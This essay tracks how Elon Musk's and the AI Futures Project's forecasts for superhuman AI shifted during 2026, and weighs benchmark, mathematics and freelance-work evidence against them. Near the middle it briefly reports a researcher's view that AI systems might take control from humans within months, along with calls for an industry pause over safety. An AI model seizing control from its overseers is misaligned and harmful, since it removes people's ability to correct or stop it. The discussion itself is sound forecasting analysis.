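The first row partly reflects corrected mistakes. The old model in effect assumed that improvements do not get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much partial automation would speed up research. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from AI's time horizon growing more slowly than the group had expected. The new dates were therefore weak evidence that AI itself had slowed down, although people could easily have read them as a sign that it had.

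With every parameter at Lifland's median setting, the model's forecast is an automated coder in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034, as jessicata recorded. Lifland's own median for the automated coder was later, in mid-2032, because he expected the model to contain errors he had not found and thought that a shortage of training data might slow progress.

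Kokotajlo's settings put the automated coder in late 2029. He was torn, because he felt intuitively that it could not be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model for lack of a better method. The date moved to 2034 if he assumed that the doublings would not speed up and kept his other settings the same, and back to 2030 if he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four months, as it had recently.

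This sensitivity is the model's main weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing the acceleration parameter alone could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. The two models roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both extrapolate far from a few years of data.

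### How newspapers reported the new dates

On 27 January, five days after Musk's talk, the AI Futures Project complained that journalists had misread the change in its forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named articles in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post.

The group objected to three things in articles about its forecasts. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027. Most treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although they were based on Lifland's settings. Most also compared the group's old mode with a new median or with the date from the median settings.

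A mode is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10 percent chance in each of the next eight years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent. A journalist who reported the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed any of the probabilities.

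Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 in January 2025. It moved to 2028 that February and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025 and later moved to January 2035. The newspapers were therefore right that the group now expected AGI later, but 2027 was the wrong starting point, and comparing it with Lifland's date of July 2034 would suggest a delay of seven years. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. It wrote to all the publications, and the one that replied denied that its article contained any error.

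Lifland's median date for AGI is January 2035, although with his settings the model reaches superintelligence, a higher bar, in July 2034. The dates can fall in this order because the July 2034 date comes from a single run with every parameter at its middle value, while the January 2035 date is the median of thousands of runs in which the parameters vary, which Lifland then adjusted by judgment.

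### Metaculus, expert surveys and betting markets

In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than in February 2025. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows a median of April 2033 on 26 February.

Their question requires a single AI system to meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, conducted with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from the car's instructions. It must score at least 90 percent overall on a large exam covering dozens of subjects, and at least 75 percent in each subject. It must also solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming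 problems on the first attempt.

Musk's "smarter than any human" is a different standard from the Metaculus test. An AI that reasoned better than every living scientist would still fail the test if it could not build the model car. An AI could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs or contribute to research, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, because none of the conditions involves a long project or an original idea. The people who answer the question are also unusually interested in AI, which may make their predicted dates too early.

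Broader groups of experts gave later dates. In a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50 percent chance that by 2047 AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people. The same researchers expected AI to take much longer to automate every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. They also had a poor forecasting record. In 2022 they expected that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

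The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics.

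One of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that this was only 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved 3. That makes the jump less impressive, but the median expert had expected it to take five years.

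In one of the panel's best-known forecasts, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" AI progress, the fastest of three scenarios, at the end of 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23 percent, expecting some colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

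In spring 2026, the panel gave a year for AGI for the first time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that the median expert said 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. Under the strict definition used, AI would have to beat all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly every task in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of a person, and most of the panel would have to agree that it had done so.

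In an article that seems to date from late 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, implied an 11 to 15 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. These prices are a poor measure of the chance that AGI would arrive, because OpenAI might announce it for commercial reasons or another company might build it first. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, traders thought AGI was as likely to come after 2036 as before.

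### The odds by the end of 2026 and 2027

The forecast closest to Musk's came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra gave a 5 percent chance that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to achieve ambitious long-term goals in any field better than that field's leading expert, in similar time and at similar cost. Such an AI would have to be better at physics than Einstein and at statecraft than Kissinger. This standard is close to the strictest reading of Musk's phrase, but it leaves out physical skill.

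Cotra also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by then, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and progress would slow by less than a quarter. This was the main way she could imagine AI overtaking every expert so soon. As for more ordinary tasks, she thought AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party by December 2026, but probably not a wedding for 100 guests.

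Kokotajlo gave a 9 percent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 but did not say which milestone he meant. Lifland gave no figure for superintelligence by the end of 2027, but his other forecasts allow a rough estimate. He gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 3 percent.

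That calculation includes cases in which superintelligence arrives as late as mid-2028, so it slightly overstates the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027. But it leaves out cases in which automated coders arrive in the second half of 2027, and in the group's model early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff. The estimate can't be much more precise than "a few percent".

| Forecaster | Event | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2027 | Source |
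|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | "Might" happen | Certain, if taken literally | World Economic Forum |
| Cotra | AI better than the leading expert in any field | 5% | Not given | Planned Obsolescence |
| Kokotajlo | "Things going crazy" | 9% | Not given | AI Futures Project |
| Lifland | Superintelligence | Below 10% | A few percent (estimated above) | AI Futures Project |
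| Metaculus users | AGI, by the four conditions | Below 25% | Below 25% | 80,000 Hours |
| Kalshi and Polymarket traders | OpenAI announces AGI | 11–15% | Not given | The Information |

The gap between Musk and the forecasters may be small for 2026, because Musk's "might" is compatible with a 5 percent chance, but it is very large for 2027. Even if "no later than next year" meant only a 90 percent chance, that would be about 30 times the estimate from Lifland's numbers. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Lifland's superintelligence has to be far more capable than the best human, while Musk's AI only has to be more capable. But Lifland gave only a 10 percent chance that AI could replace the programmers at one AI company by mid-2027, which would be a much smaller achievement than the one Musk forecast.

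The host of the 80,000 Hours episode would have been "pretty shocked" to see fully automated AI research in 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt expected Anthropic's similar forecast to be clearly wrong by mid-2027.

The forecasters were less sure than a comparison of their medians with Musk's deadline would suggest. Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come before mid-2027 and another 10 percent that it would come after 2085. Kokotajlo thought there was a 6 percent chance of no AGI even by 2050. An automated coder in early 2027 would have surprised Lifland but not proved him wrong. Judging forecasters like him requires checking, across many predictions, whether the events they call 10 percent likely happen about that often. Musk's single forecast would fail if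 superhuman AI had not arrived by 1 January 2028.

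## How Musk's date and the forecasters' dates moved from February to November 2026

Between February and November 2026, Musk moved his date for superhuman AI later, while the AI Futures Project and several other forecasters moved theirs earlier. By the end of August he was predicting the end of 2027 and no longer mentioned 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasters started the year expecting AI to replace programmers in about 2029 or 2032. In November they concluded AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

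### What Musk said after Davos

*Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Musk telling The Economist in July that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years". This repeated his Davos forecast about humanity collectively, but with "may" instead of "probably". The article's headline leaves out "the sum of", as does that of a report from the Thai news agency InfoQuest, *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). Someone who read only the headlines could have thought that Musk now expected AI to pass individual humans in 2031, but neither article quotes him on that.

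Musk gave a new date on 31 August, in a reply on X to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel. He wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would have superhuman ability at "anything digital", by which he meant work that does not involve "shaping atoms". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post.

This forecast was firmer than the one Musk made at Davos in January, which he had qualified with "might" and "I would say". It was also clearer because it excluded physical work, and at Davos he had not said whether that counted. The new forecast covers everything people do on computers, so it will be wrong if anyone can still do one of those things better than any AI at the end of 2027.

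*'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'*, in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, lists fields that Musk supposedly named, including legal work, accounting and customer support. The newspaper took the list from a summary circulating on X, but the post that Marcus reproduces mentions no fields.

In September Musk replied to François Chollet, the computer scientist behind the ARC-AGI tests. Chollet had reposted his May 2021 forecast that nearly every science would effectively become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative. According to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Musk said that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

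About three weeks after limiting his forecast to digital work, Musk had apparently dropped the limit. Chollet's examples included chemistry, medicine and archaeology, and archaeology requires physical work such as digging. Musk may have meant only the intellectual side of these fields, but he didn't say so.

"By 2028" is also unclear. If it means before 2028 begins, it adds nothing to "by the end of 2027", so he probably meant some time during 2028. Jin summarises the forecast as "within the next year and a half", which would end in early 2028. Either way, Musk's forecast now extended past the deadline he set at Davos.

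Some writers did not notice that Musk had changed the date. In a 15 October column on the Chinese portal Sina, 松涛 still reported that Musk expected AGI in 2026, citing interviews from earlier in the year.

### How far the date slipped

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would become smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, about 29 months later, he gave the end of 2027. His date had moved by 24 months, or about 0.83 months for every month that passed.

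In his first forecast, Musk put superhuman AI about 21 months away. In his latest, 29 months later, he put it 16 months away, only five months closer. At that rate, the remaining 16 months would take 16 ÷ (5/29), or about 93 months, to pass, and superhuman AI would arrive in the spring of 2034. This is not a serious forecast, since it extends a line through two points and a real breakthrough would end the pattern at once. But it shows how little someone can rely on the dates if they have only Musk's word to go on.

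The collective forecast date slipped even faster, since in July 2026 it was still about five years away, as it had been in the 2024 interview that Marcus quoted.

Marcus wrote in September that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027". This is a little unfair, because the claim had also changed. In 2024 Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human, while in 2026 he predicted without qualification that it would do anything that can be done on a computer. Leaving out physical work makes the new claim easier to meet, but "anything" makes it harder than the less demanding readings of the old one. A forecaster who raises the standard can reasonably name a later year, but Musk never said he was raising it or explained what had gone wrong with his 2025 forecast.

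At Davos in January, Musk said that superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2026 and gave 2027 as his outer limit. In an August post, he said it would arrive by the end of 2027. That was 12 months later than his earlier date but still within his outer limit, which he did not move until September.

### The forecasters start to move earlier

The AI Futures Project could check its own record because its scenario *AI 2027* made many dated predictions. On 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they thought slower growth in computing power and staff might delay it further.

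As more data came in, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July and to between 70 and 90 percent in August.

The group first shortened its timelines on 2 April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches the top experts at virtually all mental tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

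Two changes explain much of Kokotajlo's shift. He now thought that AI's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete, was doubling every 4 months, where his earlier estimate was 5.5. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast trend. He also lowered the horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. (These are tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time.)

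Suppose the horizon starts at three hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. Under the old settings, the horizon must reach three years, or 6,000 hours, which takes about 11 doublings at 5.5 months each, or 60 months. Under the new settings, it must reach one year, which takes about 9.4 doublings at 4 months each, or 38 months. By this rough calculation, the new settings bring the automated coder forward by nearly two years. Kokotajlo's own date moved by less because he thinks the doublings will speed up, which shortens both periods.

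The first change came mostly from data. The second was a judgment, which Kokotajlo said he made because he found Opus 4.6 impressive. That isn't a bad reason, but another careful person could have used the same model and left the requirement at three years.

Besides the tests, Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They also noted that researchers they respected at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research even sooner than the group did, but gave this only a little weight because plenty of other researchers disagreed.

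### Measuring how much AI helps

By August the group was less happy with time horizons, because nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace a programmer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so growth is measured in the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading companies were working twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

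The first number is the weak point. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was that AI made them four times as fast, but people are often bad at judging this. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 would bring the automated coder forward to about September 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 would delay it to about May 2029.

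The group combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on the companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's overall median was now November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They called this a small change.

Lifland was still extremely unsure, giving a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Two weeks later Musk wrote, without giving a range, that AI would do everything digital by the end of 2027.

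### The November revision

On 10 November the group hurriedly published a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) warned that the modelling might contain errors but said these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up was due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. That would put the world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In January, newspapers had reported that the group was backing away from that scenario.

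A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Experiments need chips as well as staff, so a laboratory whose staff work 1.7 times as fast will usually progress less than 1.7 times as fast.

All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

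They tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI is doing | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up for each point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
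| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which better software alone makes progress accelerate | During 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence, because most of the methods depend on either METR's estimate or reports from Anthropic and its staff. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. By the same arithmetic as before, the low end would mean that AI was making progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

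The last row also has an odd history, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. The group mostly trusted METR and looked for the fault in its own model, but could not settle on an explanation. It then used the few model runs that had matched METR's figure to forecast what would happen next. That is a standard technique, though those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons.

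Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August he had expected the automated coder in January 2030, but now he thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

| Forecast made | Musk: superhuman AI | Kokotajlo's median: automated coder | Lifland's median: automated coder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Perhaps the end of 2026; no later than 2027 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | World Economic Forum, AI Futures Project |
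| April 2026 | No new date | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2026 | End of 2027 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Marcus, Lifland and colleagues |
| September 2026 | End of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest | No new date | No new date | Jin |
| November 2026 | No new date | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

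AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is close to reading B of Musk's phrase, and "before 2028" is the deadline he set at Davos. In January, Kokotajlo's median for that kind of AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. By November, the group gave Musk roughly an even chance of being right, at least on that reading. His forecast was no longer eccentric, though he had made it with far more confidence than the group had.

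The group assumed in its dates that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much, although it wanted a slowdown. It called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thought companies were not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. In mid-September, according to 松涛, Amodei had proposed that the whole industry slow the development of its most advanced models, and Altman and Musk had quickly supported him. Two months earlier, Musk had told The Economist that even if AI had a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". If the companies do slow down, the group's dates will no longer apply, but Musk set no conditions on his, so they will count as too early.

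### Others who changed their minds

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November by the military news site Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. Musk's August forecast also named 2027, but as a deadline rather than the earliest possible date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, though people had quoted him the previous winter on how slowly AI was becoming useful. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take control from humans within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. People who change their minds write about it more often than people who don't, so a collection like this probably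 exaggerates how far opinion had moved.

Altman changed his mind before METR's report came out. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath for Time, which people were quoting on X by 1 September, he said that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short path to superintelligence. "Now I think it may happen," he said. He gave no date, and the statement was milder than his claim in July that the singularity had already begun.

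Marcus was unimpressed and pointed out that thirteen months earlier, Altman had been saying GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. If that had been true, superintelligence should not have seemed far away. Altman may have been exaggerating in 2025, or he may use "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond PhD-level ability, and the interviewer could usefully have asked him which.

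### Marcus's complaint about the press

Marcus published his essay on 2 September, two days after Musk's post about digital work. It mainly criticised journalists, and the interview with Altman was a side issue. He argued that many individuals had noticed Musk repeating the same forecast with later dates, but that the press rarely challenged him and just reported what he said, as it had done for a decade with his forecasts about driverless cars. Marcus added that Musk's errors were always ones that would push up his share price, and that reporters should ask about this motive, as political reporters routinely do.

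His example was an article published that morning in The Information about Musk's forecasts for a billion humanoid robots. Marcus credited it with explaining why Musk wanted to build them, but said it did not assess whether the numbers were plausible. Marcus had asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as the reporter could have done, and Brooks called the robot forecast a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

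Marcus named two exceptions. Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist had challenged Musk in a recent interview, and Ronan Farrow had challenged Altman in The New Yorker.

The January coverage of Davos mostly supports his charge, since hardly any of it mentioned Musk's earlier dates for superhuman AI. But the charge is too broad if it covers all of Musk's forecasts, because some reporters were willing to check his record on cars and robots, where anyone can see whether the product exists.

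Later reports were no better. Ingham did not mention any earlier forecast of when AI would overtake people, and used the five-year figure to suggest that small British firms should adopt AI quickly. InfoQuest wrote only that it remained to be seen whether Musk was right, and Jin expressed no doubt. Free Press Journal reminded readers that Musk had made aggressive predictions about AI before, but did not say what they were or how they had turned out, which a reader would need to know before discounting the new one.

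At least one website keeps the kind of record that Marcus wanted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by 4 September and marked four as missed, including Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong.

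Marcus's point about motive is harder to test. Musk had more at stake by the summer, because SpaceX, which owned xAI, had sold shares to the public in June. Ingham reported that the sale had briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI have also been too early, an error that would help him. But a sincere optimist would make the same error, and there is little sign that these forecasts move share prices. Tesla's shares rose on the day of the Davos forecast, but that probably had more to do with its robotaxis.

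### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

On 24 October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have been a mistake to respond to every AI forecast by expecting less, as someone who had read only Marcus might have done.

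Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them. Todd had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, but it did so in April. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

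Marcus also misjudged the progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw it, in July 2025, and Todd notes that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus could still be right about Musk and the press, but journalists who adopted all of his scepticism would have misled their readers about mathematics.

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a slight exaggeration. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, they expected a top score of 40 percent and the actual figure was 40.7. Much of the surprise came after 2025, and by September 2026 the best FrontierMath score had reached 94 percent. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have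 had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd agrees, and this is one of the better arguments for the sceptics.

Todd suggests expecting company leaders' promises to take one to three times as long as stated. Anyone who had assumed that something promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

Musk said at Davos that superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2026, a little over 11 months away. Under Todd's rule, the wait could be up to three times as long, about 34 months, so superhuman AI should arrive between the end of 2026 and November 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher falls within that range. Musk said more firmly that superhuman AI would come no later than 2027. Applying the rule to that date gives a much wider range, from the end of 2027 to late 2031.

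The rule is a rough summary of how company leaders did as a group, not of how Musk did. Todd also worked it out after the event, mostly from measurable results such as test scores and revenue, but there is no agreed measure of "smarter than any human".

Musk's record on cars suggests that three may be too small a number for him. He had promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and they still had not arrived when he spoke in Davos. His forecast of superhuman AI, however, doesn't depend only on his own companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could also make it come true.

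## Whether the forecast was coming true by December 2026

By early December 2026, Musk's forecast had come true on the least demanding reading of "smarter than any human", which is that AI beats the best people on most hard tests of knowledge and reasoning (A). It had not come true if he meant AI that matches the best specialists in nearly every field (B) or beats everyone at everything (C). His deadline was the end of 2027, so the forecast had not yet failed on those two readings.

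### Proofs, puzzles and exams

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code rather than a readable paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Volunteers confirmed that the standard Lean version of the hypothesis states it correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that his theorem exactly matches the standard version, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.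 The third check is easy to overlook, but even a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, although hardly anyone understands it yet. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, but later said that was a joke.

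How much of the credit belongs to Claude is less clear. By his own account, Alpöge chose the starting idea and the setting in which to try it, and Claude then far surpassed him. The work took about six weeks. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) guessed that Alpöge's run of successes came partly from skill in steering AI and partly from better models and more computing power. In August, Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of the function's zeros that provably obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Alpöge's guidance, a better model or both might explain the difference between August and November.

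A person and an AI produced the Riemann proof together, so it doesn't quite show an AI outdoing every person, but there is other evidence for reading A in mathematics. In September an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once a month later. Even before the Riemann proof, Todd wrote that AI had arguably gone beyond human-level problem solving in mathematics.

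The evidence from puzzles is a little weaker. In ARC-AGI-3, a player enters a small turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special setup. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent.

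The two setups differ in what the model remembers, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains in its account of the previous version. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The previous version scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer way to compare models with people, while the standard one is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

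Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only matches people, who can also solve all the games. The earlier Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels, but the best person performs far better than the median.

AI has a clearer win on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. That is almost certainly more than any one person could score, because nobody is an expert in all the subjects. A chemist might still beat the model on the chemistry questions, and it is unclear from Musk's phrase whether that would count against his forecast.

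### Work that somebody would pay for

On reading B, the result that best supports Musk's forecast is about AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments, comparing it with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

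Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Going from 1 to 2.3 takes 1.2 doublings, so if the trend was steady, AI had caught up with the best expert attempts less than four months earlier.

The same model did much worse at ordinary freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. Opus 5.5 managed this in about 21 percent of projects, according to Anthropic's November announcement, and Fable 5.2 in 41.3 percent. Matching a working freelancer is easier than matching the best specialist in the field, and the strongest model on the list still failed to do it in nearly six projects out of ten. Reading B would require it to meet a higher standard almost every time.

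Scores on the index have also risen very fast. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025, and thirteen months later the best score was 41.3 percent. Todd says one of his own mistakes was to overlook that, on many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Counted that way, the score has doubled four times, and one more doubling at the same pace would bring it to about 83 percent by February 2027. It would be rash to count on this, because the last doubling came from a single model and the projects that AI still fails are presumably the hard ones.

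Epoch AI set a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against what they would expect of a colleague. None met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

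Exams seldom expose the weaknesses Epoch AI found. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts, struggled to identify the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. The study covers one organisation with demanding standards, and graders who know the job may be harsh on anyone who does it differently. Even so, an AI at the level of reading B should have passed at least one task.

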